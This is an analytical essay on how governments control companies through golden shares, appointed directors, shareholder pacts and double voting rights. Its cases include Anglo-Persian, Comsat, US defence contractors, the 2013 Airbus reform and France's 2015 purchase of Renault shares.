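A takeover bid costs money even if it fails, because the bidder has to pay lawyers and bankers and arrange finance. Let *c* be that cost, *g* the bidder's gain if the government clears the deal, before subtracting the cost, and *p* the probability of clearance. A bidder that cares only about its average profit will bid if:

*p* × *g* > *c*

Suppose a bid costs £30 million and success is worth £200 million. Bidding is worthwhile only if the chance of clearance is above 15%, since 15% of £200 million is £30 million. At 10%, the expected gain is £20 million, which is less than the cost of the bid, so the company doesn't bid and the minister doesn't use the veto.

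Now suppose that twenty companies are each considering a bid for a different protected business, and that ministers would clear ten of the bids and refuse the other ten. The number of vetoes depends on how well the companies can predict the decision:

| What the companies know | Bids | Vetoes | Companies deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what ministers would decide | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What ministers would decide, with 90% accuracy | 10 | 1 | 10 |
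| Only that half the bids would succeed | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In the middle row, nine of the ten acceptable buyers bid, and so does one unacceptable buyer that misread the government. The remaining acceptable buyer and the other nine unacceptable buyers stay away.

The government's preferences are the same in all three rows, and it would never let an unacceptable buyer through. Only the companies' knowledge changes. The number of vetoes is therefore a better measure of how often bidders misjudge ministers than of ministers' power.

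A government may issue no vetoes because it would approve every bid, or because its golden share deters companies from bidding. If twenty companies were interested, all twenty would bid in the first case but fewer would in the second. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to know how many bids there would have been without the share. The rush for the electricity companies after their golden shares expired is useful evidence because it shows how bidders behaved once the shares were gone.

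Companies often have to guess how likely a government is to use its veto. When an MP asked in December 1989 for the government's policy on the trade department's golden shares, the minister replied that decisions would depend on "the particular circumstances of each company" (Hansard, 1989). This left the government free to decide each case separately, but gave bidders almost no way to predict its decision. Such vague criteria can deter harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones.

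Bargaining makes vetoes rarer still. If the bidder with a 10% chance could raise it to 60% by making promises that cost £60 million, its gain from success would fall to £140 million, but its expected gain would rise from £20 million to £84 million. Bidding would now be worthwhile. The public would see a friendly takeover with some commitments, and might conclude that the golden share had played no part.

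A bidder can also wait for a golden share to expire. Hansard records that the Jaguar share would lapse on 31 December 1990, so a buyer in late 1989 could avoid the veto by waiting about a year. Suppose the delay cut the gain from £200 million to £150 million but made clearance certain. After the £30 million cost of the bid, waiting would be worth £120 million, while bidding at once with a 50% chance of clearance would be worth £70 million. A share like Jaguar's may therefore delay a takeover without preventing it, and ministers give up less by waiving it as the expiry date approaches.

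When the veto covers a company's own decisions, managers who want to close a plant can ask a minister privately and drop the idea if the answer is no. This costs much less than launching a takeover bid. The Granite City dispute became public because U.S. Steel told its workers about the plan before the government objected. If the company had called the commerce secretary first, there might have been no record of a dispute.

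### What would be better evidence

Counting the bids that companies withdraw, or prepare and never launch, would reveal more about the influence of golden shares than counting formal vetoes. CFIUS already reports how many buyers abandon deals over security concerns, and governments could publish similar figures for golden shares. Those figures would still miss companies that gave up before contacting the government. The best evidence on those companies would be in their board papers and their advisers' files.

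Researchers can also compare the first version of a deal with the last. At ZIM, the changes so far concern shipping routes, cargo and the golden share, which all matter to the state, while the price has not changed. This is good evidence that the need for consent is shaping the deal. But we cannot tell from these changes how much they are worth, because a company may promise to do what it would have done anyway.

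Government archives could show what ministers privately told bidders and whether they were ready to carry out a threat. They would help with cases like Granite City, where public accounts differ on what the government did. They would be less useful for measuring deterrence, since they would not record buyers who never approached the government.

Share prices are a quicker but rougher guide. In its 2010 ruling on Portugal Telecom, the EU's court reasoned that the possibility of a state refusal could lower a company's share value. ZIM's shares traded at $30.60 at the end of November 2026, well below the $35 offer, which suggests investors saw a real risk that the sale would fail or take a long time.

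Turning that gap into a probability requires guessing what the shares would be worth without the deal. Ignoring dividends and the cost of waiting, a price of $30.60 implies a 56% chance of success if the shares would otherwise fall to $25, but only about 27% if they would fall to $29. The lower figure is at least plausible because ZIM's business has improved since the buyers set their price. Its quarterly profit rose from $123 million to $830 million in a year, and the investment bank Fearnley Securities now values the shares at $36, more than Hapag-Lloyd is offering.

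## What can a government-appointed director do?

A government-appointed director can find out what a company is planning and argue against it before the board decides, but one vote is rarely enough to stop it. The director also owes loyalty to the company, not to the minister who appointed them, unless a law or agreement changes that duty. Such directors have had the most power where they also held a veto or a majority of board seats. The five government directors of the Union Pacific Railroad had neither, and they did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier fraud of the 1860s.

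### What a seat adds to a veto

A minister with a golden share might not get involved in a plan until the company asks for consent. A director can hear about it months earlier, while managers are still comparing options. Directors also see far more of a company's records than shareholders do. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have called that access "essentially unfettered", according to Verstein's (2018) study of American defence contractors, *The Corporate Governance of National Security*.

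A director can also raise subjects that a veto does not cover, such as the neglect of a factory. The government's director can ask for the maintenance figures, propose a bigger budget and vote for it. But on a board of eleven, the proposal needs five other votes if everyone attends.

One director among eleven usually can't decide important matters, so a single seat doesn't usually give control. Under the American definition for investment screening, in the *Control* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, board representation and special shares can both be means of control, but only if they give the holder the power to decide such matters.

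### Whom the director serves

Under Britain's Companies Act, directors owe their duties to the company. They must do what they think is most likely to make it succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, and they must use their own judgment. The Act makes no general exception for a director chosen by a minister, although a company's articles can allow some departures from independent judgment.

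Delaware law is similar. A director elected by one class of shareholders owes that class no special duty, and a corporation cannot use its charter to waive the duty of loyalty.

Suppose closing a plant would save a company £50 million a year but put 2,000 people out of work. The government's director could argue that the company would lose orders or skilled staff it will need later, but could not properly vote against the closure just because the minister wants to protect jobs before an election. *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom* (2017), an article by the Delaware law firm Young Conaway, argues that governments invest mainly for social benefits and political rewards, which puts their directors in "a troubling fiduciary position".

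Confidentiality makes the seat less useful as a source of information. A director who learns of a planned closure normally cannot tell the minister privately, because directors are expected under American law to keep the company's confidences even from the shareholder who nominated them. They must also tell the board anything important they know about a matter it is deciding. An official on the board who has heard that a regulator is about to fine the company may therefore have to choose between telling the board and keeping the government's information confidential.

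The conflict is sharper for serving American officials. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation whose board they sit on. When the FBI asked whether its staff could join nonprofit boards as part of their jobs, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel replied in *Service on the Board of Directors of Non-Federal Entities* (1996) that they could not, unless a statute authorised it, the organisation released them from their duties to it, or the government granted a waiver. Trump's letter appointing a Commerce Department lawyer to the U.S. Steel board does not mention a waiver, though the government may have granted one separately.

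A statute can settle to whom a government-appointed director owes loyalty. According to a document from NIST, the American standards agency, the Justice Department has said that an official who joins a board under an act of Congress owes a duty only to the United States. This is clearer for the official but worse for the other shareholders, because the director has no duty to them.

People may also find it hard to sue the federal government when it controls a company. They can do so only in federal court and only where a statute allows the claim, as Kahan and Rock explain in *When the Government Is the Controlling Shareholder*.

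If the state is also the company's customer or regulator, the director may be on both sides of a negotiation. Directors usually handle this by declaring the conflict and leaving the room. But if a ministry buys most of the company's output, its director would then miss the discussions that matter most to the ministry.

### The railroad directors who could not stop a fraud

The U.S. Congress created the Union Pacific in 1862 to build the eastern part of the first transcontinental railroad, with land and loans from the government. Shareholders were to elect at least thirteen directors, and the U.S. president would appoint two. In 1864 Congress changed this to fifteen elected directors and five government directors. Elected directors had to hold fifty shares of $100 each, but this rule did not apply to the government directors.

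Union Pacific's five government directors looked well placed to protect the public's money. Every committee had to include at least one of them, and they had to answer the interior secretary's questions about the railroad. Later, when the company was called the Union Pacific Railway, the secretary and the president also passed the government directors' annual reports on to Congress.

But the railroad's leading investors controlled a construction company, Crédit Mobilier. They had the railroad pay this company inflated prices, so they could make money from building the line even if running it never made a profit. The U.S. House of Representatives later investigated how one of them, the congressman Oakes Ames, had distributed Crédit Mobilier stock to other members of Congress.

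One beneficiary was James Brooks, a government director and New York congressman, who had obtained Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. The House censured him and Ames in 1873.

The Union Pacific's five government directors would have struggled even if all five had been honest, because the other fifteen directors could outvote them and the profits went to a company where they had no seat. They could otherwise only report the problem to the government, where some legislators held the stock. The arrangement nevertheless lasted for decades, and the Union Pacific Railway's *Report of Government directors, 1896* was two pages long.

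### Two directors with a veto at Anglo-Persian Oil

In May 1914 the British government agreed to invest £2.2 million in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, to secure fuel for the navy. It spent most of the money on ordinary shares, according to The Spectator (1914). The deal gave the government 53% of the shares and the right to appoint two directors, who could veto any act of the company or its subsidiaries, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*.

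Either director could reject a resolution of the board or of any committee. The other directors could then appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy. The Treasury refused to limit the veto formally, but it promised in a letter to use it only on general policy. The letter, which the government did not publish until Hansard (1929) printed it, gave four examples:

- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
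- a sale of the business or a change in the company's status
- new exploitation and the sites of wells
- oil sales to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with other buyers that might endanger the Admiralty's supplies

The government was open about instructing its directors. A minister said that when they needed instructions, they consulted the Treasury or the Admiralty, depending on the subject (Hansard, 1922). At the end of 1919 Lord Inchcape represented both departments on a board of fifteen (Hansard, 1919), where his veto and the departments' backing mattered much more than his single vote.

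The chancellor said in 1965 that the government had "never interfered formally" in the company, although it had always kept in very close contact (Hansard, 1965). The two government-appointed directors at the time took a full part in commercial management and received the same fees as their colleagues. The chancellor's answer implies that nobody had used the veto in half a century, though it may still have had an effect, as an unused golden share can.

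The government also treated its promise as binding. When critics wanted it to force the company to cut petrol prices in 1929, the prime minister refused, citing the 1914 assurance. The refusal was good for the other shareholders, who had invested on those terms, but it disappointed anyone who expected a state-controlled oil company to sell cheap petrol.

Parliament learned little from the arrangement. When an MP complained in 1918 that there had been no statement on the company's progress since 1914, the minister referred him to its annual reports and the chairman's speeches (Hansard, 1918).

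If the government's aim was to keep a supplier of naval fuel in British hands without running it from Whitehall, the arrangement worked. The directors' contribution is hard to judge, because the government also had a supply contract and enough shares to replace the rest of the board.

### The president's three directors at Comsat

In 1962 Congress set up Comsat, a private company, to run the American part of a global satellite network. The company had fifteen directors (U.S. Congress, 1962). The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. If the two groups of shareholders disagreed, the president's three directors could decide the vote.

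The three directors had no veto, however, and the law did not require them to report to the president. Lyndon Johnson's first choices, in 1964, were the chairman of General Motors, a trade union leader and a university president, all of whom had demanding jobs elsewhere.

Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, recorded doubts about Comsat's three government-appointed directors. Their presence might make the United States responsible for what the company did overseas, and small investors might take it as a sign that the government was recommending the shares.

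The state had much stronger ways to influence Comsat than by appointing directors. The Federal Communications Commission regulated its prices and licensed its ground stations, and the space agency NASA launched its satellites. The Defense Department, which had paid for 22% of U.S. overseas telephone business in 1961, was a potentially huge customer. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-624* (1962) also required the president to review the company's activities continuously.

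Appointing officials from those bodies would have created a conflict of interest. Levin noted that the government still had to decide whether to charge Comsat the full cost of launches. A NASA official on the board would have had a duty to seek a low price for Comsat while also representing NASA's interest in a high one.

Presidential appointees probably had the most influence at the beginning, when they were the entire board. Under the U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the part of the Act that established the company, the president's appointees served as directors until the first shareholders' meeting. Kennedy noted in a statement on the appointments that the company's articles also needed the president's approval. According to COMSAT History's *David Melamed*, an oral history, the early directors had to arrange the sale of shares and judge, without enough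 information to be sure, whether satellites could make money.

Comsat launched its first commercial satellite in 1965. By then shareholders were electing twelve of its directors, and it is hard to credit the three appointed by the US president with much of what followed.

### How American defence contractors shut out their foreign owners

The United States now uses security directors much more in defence companies with foreign investors. Such a company can do classified work only if the investor cannot access the secrets or disrupt the contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* section sets out the main arrangements, and *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, describes the usual membership of each board.

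| Foreign investor's position | Arrangement | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot elect a director | Board resolution | No security directors, but the company promises to keep the investor away from secrets |
| Minority investor with a right to a seat | Security control agreement | At least one outside director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | Three outside directors, one or two cleared managers, and one or two inside directors for the owner |
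| Effective control, with the owner shut out | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three proxy holders or trustees, who elect the other directors |

An outside director looks after national security, while an inside director represents the foreign owner. Proxy holders cast the owner's votes in its place. The owner nominates the outside directors or proxy holders, but the agency must approve them. They must be American citizens with security clearance and normally have no previous connection to the company or its owner.

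About 400 companies had outside directors or proxy holders in 2015, according to the agency's answer to an information request from Verstein. Government-approved members held most or all of the board seats at nearly 90% of these companies, and 76 of the companies had proxy holders. Holland & Knight (2022), an American law firm, reported a broader count of more than 600 facilities operating under some kind of arrangement by 2022.

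A proxy agreement is almost the reverse of a golden share. The foreign owner keeps its claim on profits and the right to approve or reject a few major decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of a substantial part of the business. The proxy holders decide nearly everything else.

A special security agreement lets the owner take part in ordinary business decisions but keeps it out of sensitive work. Inside directors, whom the owner nominates, cannot see classified information, even when they need it to understand the company's risks. The owner cannot get around this restriction by nominating someone who already has clearance.

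The outside directors and cleared managers form a government security committee. It sets the rules for protecting secrets, checks that the company follows them and meets the agency at least once a year. It also reviews visits from the owner, and a separate plan covers emails, phone calls and video meetings. The company cannot share essential computer systems with its parent.

These agreements try to settle the conflict of duties in writing. Verstein found that the government's template claims to override state company law and tells outside directors to act in the national interest. *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), published by the agency's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, is less absolute. It says that these boards must serve "multiple masters" and still owe duties to shareholders. This guidance would give little help to a director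 who had to weigh a modest security gain against a huge commercial loss.

### Do security directors protect secrets?

The evidence on whether these directors improve security is mixed. About 19% of companies with these arrangements received a "commendable" security rating in 2014, compared with 17% of defence facilities generally in 2012. But in a 2011 report, 1.7% of foreign-influenced companies had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 0.7% of others. Foreign-influenced companies face greater risks and closer inspection, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the directors.

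Some failures were serious. The American arm of BAE Systems, the company whose foreign shareholdings British ministers restrict, was working on the F-35 fighter under one of these agreements. It withheld security audit reports from the US government for two years by wrongly claiming that they were privileged. At another company, a proxy holder broke the agreement by becoming chief executive on nearly six times his proxy holder's pay. He remained a proxy holder even after the agency found out.

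Bad directors are hard to remove because the agency suspects that an owner who wants one gone is trying to escape supervision. One former senior official could not recall a single removal in five years. Companies told Verstein about a retired officer who could not use a laptop, and another who used jargon that only his assistant understood. The agency said in 2018 that it would withdraw approval from ineffective directors. Lawyers still warn that removing one is difficult and may prompt a complaint to the government (Brower and Capito, 2025, *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*).

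The arrangements can also deter buyers. In 1992 the French company Thomson-CSF agreed to pay $450 million for the missile business of LTV, a bankrupt American group. Thomson expected to have a few directors, but the US government wanted a proxy agreement that would give Thomson none. Thomson withdrew, and the next offer was $385 million. The $65 million difference roughly measures what control was worth to Thomson, though Verstein points out that a company hoping to obtain military secrets might also have bid more.

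### When a seat is worth having

A government-appointed director has more influence when someone can act on what the director learns. Belgium's representatives at its energy companies could not vote, but they could get a board decision suspended. They were probably more useful to their government than the three government-appointed directors at Comsat, who could vote but whose colleagues could ignore them. At Anglo-Persian, the government's two directors had both the information and a veto.

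A government without a veto needs enough seats to win votes, as it has on most defence contractors' boards. It also needs an agreed way for its directors to report to it, since they can't warn the government if they have to keep the company's secrets from it. The defence agreements solve this by requiring the security committee to report to the agency. A government appointing a single director could ask the company to agree in advance what that director may disclose and to whom. The agreement should also cover subsidiaries and important contractors, because Crédit Mobilier showed how easily insiders can move profits where a board can't see them.

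Even a director with good access needs time to use it. A 1996 government report described one who was paid $50,000 for eight days' work a year, and Verstein found some who sat on ten or more boards. The agency now expects directors to attend every board and committee meeting, visit sites and talk to the company's security staff. It said in 2018 that it would not normally approve anyone who already sat on more than three other boards. The directors get some expert help from the security officer, who advises the committee but also works for the company.

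A government that appoints loyal directors who do not understand the business can end up depending on the people it wanted to remove. During the Second World War, the American official in charge of seized enemy property replaced 80% of the board of General Dyestuff, a chemical company, and removed its president, Ernst Halbach, on the grounds that he was a front for the enemy. The new managers struggled, so the official brought Halbach back as a consultant, and he was soon earning more than the chief executive. When Congress demanded an explanation three years later, the chief executive replied that losing Halbach would "adversely affect the war effort".

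## How did Airbus limit the power of its founding states?

Airbus ended its founding states' vetoes over the whole company in 2013 and moved the most sensitive defence work into separate national companies. France and Germany can each refuse directors proposed for their own defence company, and some of those directors also sit on the main Airbus board. France, Germany and Spain agreed to hold less than 28% of Airbus in total. They have no golden share, but their combined stake of about 26% is probably still enough to stop a takeover.

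### A company built on parity

Governments divided up the work at Airbus long before they shared a company. France took the cockpit and central section, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail, according to the Université populaire de Toulouse's *Airbus un empire politiquement intouchable*. In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish manufacturers merged to form EADS, which took the name Airbus Group in 2014 and Airbus in 2017.

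A shareholder pact balanced the French and German sides. By 2012 the French state held 15% and the media and industrial group Lagardère 7.5%, and they combined their votes. On the German side, the carmaker Daimler held 15% and a consortium of public and private investors 7.5%. Spain's state holding company had 5.45%, according to Space Daily. Unlike France, which owned shares directly, Germany mostly relied on Daimler to represent its interests, as CBS News' *German government to take stake in plane maker EADS* explains.

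Together the members of the pact had just over half the votes. In March 2009, according to *Société de Gestion, de l'Aéronautique, de la Défence et de l'Espace* in the register of the Dutch financial regulator (AFM), the French holding company Sogeade owned 183 million shares, about 22.5% of the total. But the regulator counted it as having 411 million votes, or 50.5%, which is almost exactly the sum of the French, German and Spanish holdings.

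France and Germany also had veto rights over key decisions, according to AIN's *EADS Cleans Up Its State Shareholder Act* (2012). In its early years, EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each pair. This equality reassured both governments, but it meant that even a commercially sound plan could fail if it upset the balance between them.

The planned merger with Britain's BAE Systems in 2012 ran into this problem. It would have created the world's biggest aerospace and defence group, but the talks collapsed in October. Germany feared being sidelined in the merged company, while Britain worried about too much state influence, according to The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012). British ministers were in a strong position to insist because they held a special share in BAE Systems. Satisfying both governments would have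 been hard, since Britain's worries included greater German influence. However, these are press accounts of what the governments wanted, and other disagreements may have contributed to the collapse.

### The reform of 2012 and 2013

Two months later the EADS board and its main shareholders agreed to replace the pact. The failed merger had exposed the problem, but I think Daimler's and Lagardère's plans to sell their shares mattered at least as much. If Daimler had left under the old pact, Germany would have lost most of its influence over the company, because the federal government had no direct stake.

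The solution was for Germany to buy shares and France to reduce its holding until the two were equal. According to EADS (2012), the German state bank KfW would buy 2.76% of the company from Daimler and take over the private investors' part of the 7.44% held by the German consortium, giving German public bodies 10.2%. EADS would then buy back and cancel up to 15% of its shares. Cancelling the full 15% would raise the German stake from 10.2% to 12%, so Germany could reach its target without buying any more.

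France had to reduce its 15% stake and agreed to put the extra 3% in a Dutch foundation without voting rights, according to DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012). Spain could sell up to 1.15% to get closer to its target of 4% (EADS, 2013). Shareholders approved the reform on 27 March 2013, and the company amended its articles on 2 April.

| | Under the pact, in 2012 | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
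| French side | 22.5%, including Lagardère | 12% planned; 11% at the end of 2025 |
| German side | 22.5%, mostly through Daimler | 12% planned; 11% at the end of 2025 |
| Spain | 5.45% | 4% planned; 4% at the end of 2025 |
| Shares in other hands | 49% | More than 70% planned; 74% at the end of 2025 |
| Vetoes over the whole company | France and Germany, on key decisions | None |

The figures for 2025 come from Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting.

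A smaller agreement between the three governments replaced the pact. It gives each of them a right of first refusal if another sells shares. It also commits all three to vote against changes to some of the new governance rules if any of them asks. Spain benefits most from this commitment because it holds only 4% of the shares but can call on the votes of all three.

The governments therefore still act together, though on fewer subjects. In April 2013, just after the reform, the Dutch regulator attributed 244 million votes to the French government, which held 112 million shares (AFM, *The French Government*). The extra votes were probably Germany's and Spain's.

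### The 15% cap and its exceptions

No shareholder, or group of shareholders acting together, may hold more than 15% of Airbus. Unlike the limits at BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, this one applies to investors of every nationality, including governments. Airbus' *Proposed Articles of Association* (2015) explain how the company enforces the limit.

Airbus enforces its 15% shareholding limit without any minister taking part. If a fund builds up a 20% stake, the company must immediately tell it to sell the extra 5%, and those shares lose their votes and dividends. If the fund has not complied after 14 days, it loses the votes and dividends on its whole stake. The company can then transfer the extra 5% to a foundation and give the fund receipts in exchange. The fund regains the votes and dividends on its remaining 15%, while the foundation votes the other 5% until it sells the shares, which it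 must do once it has held them for more than six months.

The articles exempt any group that already held more than 15% on 2 April 2013. This covers the three founding states, which would otherwise break the cap by acting together. The exemption sets no ceiling for the group, so the 28% limit on the states' combined holding depends on the promise they made in 2012. A fourth government could join the group with the Airbus board's approval, which the board may not unreasonably refuse, but that government could not itself hold more than 15%.

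A bidder for the whole company can also exceed the cap, but only if its offer gives it at least 80% of the shares. If every shareholder except France, Germany and Spain accepted, the bidder would have 74%. Spain's 4% would bring it only to 78%, so it would need France or Germany to sell. Even then, the other governments could use their right of first refusal to buy those shares. If the current articles keep the 80% rule, France and Germany can together block any takeover without a formal veto.

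The states' position on changes to the articles is almost as strong. An amendment needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast, according to Airbus' *Annual General Meetings*. The three governments have 26% of the shares, so together they could block a change to the cap whenever turnout is below 78%, because they would then have more than a third of the votes cast.

The EU's court might object to some of Airbus's rules. It struck down a 15% cap at the airport operator BAA, and it ruled against the Volkswagen law for giving public shareholders more influence than their investment would normally bring. But Airbus's rules would be easier to defend than either, because its private shareholders voted on them and governments can invoke the treaty's exception for arms production. That exception would be harder to apply to commercial aircraft, which brought in 70% of revenue in 2025.

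### What France and Germany kept

France and Germany kept their strongest rights over the defence work they considered sensitive. The reform created a "national defence company" in each country to hold these military assets. Under a security agreement with Airbus, each government has the right to consent to three outside directors of its own national defence company. The 2012 announcement mentions other protections but does not list them.

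Two of the three outside directors in each country must also sit on the main board. According to Airbus's 2016 governance statement, reproduced by FinancialReports, Airbus proposes the French directors, the French state consents to them, and shareholders then vote on appointing them to the main board. A similar rule applies to two more directors under the German agreement. The French and German governments therefore have a say over four of the board's twelve seats.

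This is weaker than a right to appoint directors, because a government can refuse a candidate but cannot put forward its own. The 2018 governance statement on FinancialReports also bars active civil servants from the board, whereas the U.S. president chose a Commerce Department lawyer for U.S. Steel's board. The closest American parallel is a defence contractor whose foreign owner nominates outside directors, subject to approval by a Pentagon agency.

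Shareholders make the final decision on every Airbus director and can dismiss one at any time. They need a two-thirds majority, at a meeting representing at least half the capital, to elect someone the board has not proposed. A government that wanted its own candidate would struggle to reach that threshold without support from many private investors.

Four directors could not block the board either, even if they did as the governments wanted. According to Airbus' *Powers*, the most important decisions need at least ten of the twelve directors to be present or represented. If fewer attend, the board can call a second meeting, where eight are enough. Four absent directors could therefore delay the choice of a chief executive, but the other eight could go ahead at the second meeting.

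Outside the main reform, EADS also promised to consult the French state before voting its shares in Dassault Aviation, which makes France's fighter jets, and to give the state the first chance to buy those shares. The chief executive, Tom Enders, said on the same day that the company would manage its operations "without any outside interference from specific shareholders". That was true of most of the business, but the Dassault promise gave the French state a privilege that no other investor had.

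### What changed after 2013

The clearest change is that the board now decides where Airbus builds its aircraft. It approves the location of major new sites and moves of major existing activities by a simple majority, while moving the headquarters of a main subsidiary takes a qualified majority. Neither decision needs a government's consent. If Airbus wanted to move an assembly line from Germany to France, Berlin would have no power like the one Washington has over plant closures at U.S. Steel.

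Ministers can still put pressure on Airbus over jobs and sites because their governments buy its military aircraft, fund research and regulate its exports. The reform did not change any of that. The original division of work also left each country with skilled workers and plants that would be expensive to move, so Airbus has commercial reasons to keep much of the work where it is. It is therefore hard to tell from the location of its factories how much political influence remains.

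Senior appointments are slightly more informative. In early 2026 Airbus had a German chair, René Obermann, and a French chief executive, Guillaume Faury, which resembled the old balance between the two countries. In April, however, the company announced that Amparo Moraleda, who is Spanish, would succeed Obermann on 1 October (Airbus' *All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM* (2026)). No German would then hold either of the top two jobs. The German government would hardly have accepted this under strict parity, although governments may have discussed the choice in private.

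The board that shareholders approved in April has four Germans, three French members and one Spaniard. The other four are British, Danish or Norwegian, and one of the British directors is also American. The reform required only that a majority come from the EU. Airbus describes all twelve of its directors at the end of 2025 as independent, except the chief executive. A director whose appointment needed French or German consent can still count as independent.

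Airbus's growth since the reform is weak evidence that the reform worked. Revenue rose from €49.1 billion in 2011 to €73.4 billion in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and the workforce grew from about 133,000 to 165,000. But airlines wanted more aircraft over this period, and Airbus ended it with an order book worth €619 billion, so the company might have grown just as fast under the old pact. A better test would be whether Airbus made decisions that a government would previously have vetoed, but that is hard to establish because the company might never have proposed them under the old system.

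### Why separating the sensitive work helps

When several states each have a veto over the whole company, fewer proposals pass. If each state independently refuses one proposal in ten, 90% pass with one state, 81% with two and about 73% with three. The states also have an incentive to use their vetoes to bargain, for example by holding up an aircraft programme to get a factory.

If each state's veto covers only a separate company that does that state's sensitive work, only France has to approve a proposal about French missiles, and no government has to approve one about airliners. Adding a third or fourth state would not slow down the rest of the business. Governments can also accept each other's vetoes more easily. France, for example, loses little if Germany can refuse a director of a German defence company.

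The three states still act together on takeovers and the rules that protect them, which makes sense because a change of owner would affect all three at once. Their governments therefore have to keep agreeing with each other on these matters.

The approach depends on identifying the sensitive assets and placing them in one country. That is easier for a missile factory than for a technology that engineers in several countries develop together and use in both civil and military products. It is also harder when companies combine sensitive work across borders. In 2025 Airbus signed a memorandum of understanding with the Italian group Leonardo and the French group Thales to combine their European space businesses. If the combined business includes work that a government considers sensitive, the partners will have to decide which state's consent applies to it, and Italy may want the same rights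 as France and Germany.

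## What happened when France doubled its votes at Renault?

France won double votes at Renault but had to agree to use them only on a few major decisions. In April 2015 the state spent €1.26 billion on extra shares to defeat a motion to keep one vote per share. It did not warn Renault's board or its Japanese partner, Nissan, which threatened to leave the two companies' alliance agreement. A settlement that December kept the state's voting power on routine matters at about its old level. To end the dispute, Renault also gave up much of its say over Nissan.

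### The agency that manages the state's shares

The Agence des participations de l'État (APE) manages the French government's stakes in companies, including its 11% of Airbus. The government created it by decree in September 2004, according to the 2026 budget document *Participations financières de l'État*. A year earlier, a working group had complained that the state confused its roles towards public companies and interfered too much in their management, according to *L'État actionnaire* (2017), a report by France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes. The new agency was to act only as a shareholder, leaving regulation and other policies to the rest of the government.

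The agency answers directly to the finance and economy ministers. In November 2025 it had 88 companies in its portfolio, according to the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. A Sénat budget report estimated their value at €209 billion. Ten of them trade on a stock exchange, according to a 2025 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

The agency is also small for the job. The Cour des comptes counted 53 staff and found that the officers handling individual stakes had been in post for 18 months on average. Ministers' advisers often determined big decisions, and left no clear record of how they reached them.

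### How the Florange law changed the default

Some French companies, including the engine maker Safran, granted double votes in their articles before the Florange law made double votes the default at listed companies. Parliament passed the final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à reconquérir l'économie réelle* (2014), on 24 February 2014. A share now gets a second vote once the same holder has kept it registered in their name for two years. A company can opt out by changing its articles, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast.

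The senators de Montgolfier and Vincent (2015) explain in *Compte d'affectation spéciale* that the Florange law aimed to reward long-term investors and give companies a stable core of shareholders. The state benefits more than most because it rarely sells within two years. It can also sell some shares without losing influence. At the energy company GDF Suez, now Engie, the state had to keep a third of the capital until the law allowed it to hold a third of the votes instead. It then cut its stake to 32.76%, knowing that double votes would soon raise its share of the votes back above a third.

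Most companies in which the state held shares accepted the change quietly. At the telecommunications company Orange, a minority shareholder proposed opting out but won only 43.3% of the votes. The board of Air France wanted to keep single votes, so the state spent €42 million on extra shares before the meeting. Renault was a much harder case because of Nissan.

### What the extra votes were worth

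In early 2015 the state and Nissan each owned about 15% of Renault, but Nissan could not vote its shares. Renault owned 43.4% of Nissan, and French law presumes that a shareholder with more than 40% of a company controls it. A controlled company cannot vote its shares in the company that controls it. Only about 85% of Renault's shares could therefore be voted, so the state's 15% stake gave it 15/85, or 17.6%, of the votes.

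Doubling would give the state 30 votes. If no other shares qualified, the remaining 70 would have one vote each, so the state would have 30 of the 100 votes, or 30%.

As at Airbus, blocking a change to the articles takes more than a third of the votes cast. The last column of the following table shows the turnout below which the state could block a change alone.

| Situation | State's votes | All available votes | State's share | State can block alone if turnout is below |
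|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 15 | 85 | 17.6% | 53% |
| Only the state's 15% doubles | 30 | 100 | 30% | 90% |
| Others with 7% of the shares double too | 30 | 107 | 28% | 84% |
| Others with 20% double too | 30 | 120 | 25% | 75% |
| Every voting share doubles | 30 | 170 | 17.6% | 53% |
| State owns 19.7%, of which 15% has doubled | 34.7 | 100 | 34.7% | Any turnout |
| State owns 19.7%, all doubled | 39.4 | 104.7 | 37.6% | Any turnout |

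The state gains voting power only because other shareholders do not qualify for double votes. If every voting share's votes doubled, the state's share of the total would not change. Renault's board expected the state to have 28% of the votes, which is consistent with other shareholders, together holding about 7%, also getting double votes. Even then, the state could block a change to the articles at most plausible turnouts.

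The company's later figures roughly match the last row. In April 2017 Renault had 295.7 million shares and 315 million votes that holders could cast, according to its *Informations relatives au nombre total de droits de vote et d'actions* (2017). A holder with 19.7% of the shares, with double votes on all of them and no cap, would have had about 37% of those votes.

### The share purchase and the vote

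Renault's board proposed opting out of double votes at the shareholders' meeting of 30 April 2015. Renault (2015) argued that they would widen an existing imbalance, since the state would gain votes while Nissan still had none. Nissan said this would disrupt the alliance, and the German carmaker Daimler, another partner, raised the same concern.

On 8 April the state announced that it was buying 14 million Renault shares from Deutsche Bank, raising its stake from 15.01% to 19.73%. The state wanted the new shares for the meeting. They would not earn double votes for two years, but they still lifted its share of the available votes from about 17.6% to 23.2%. It could now block the motion alone at any turnout below about 70%, up from 53%.

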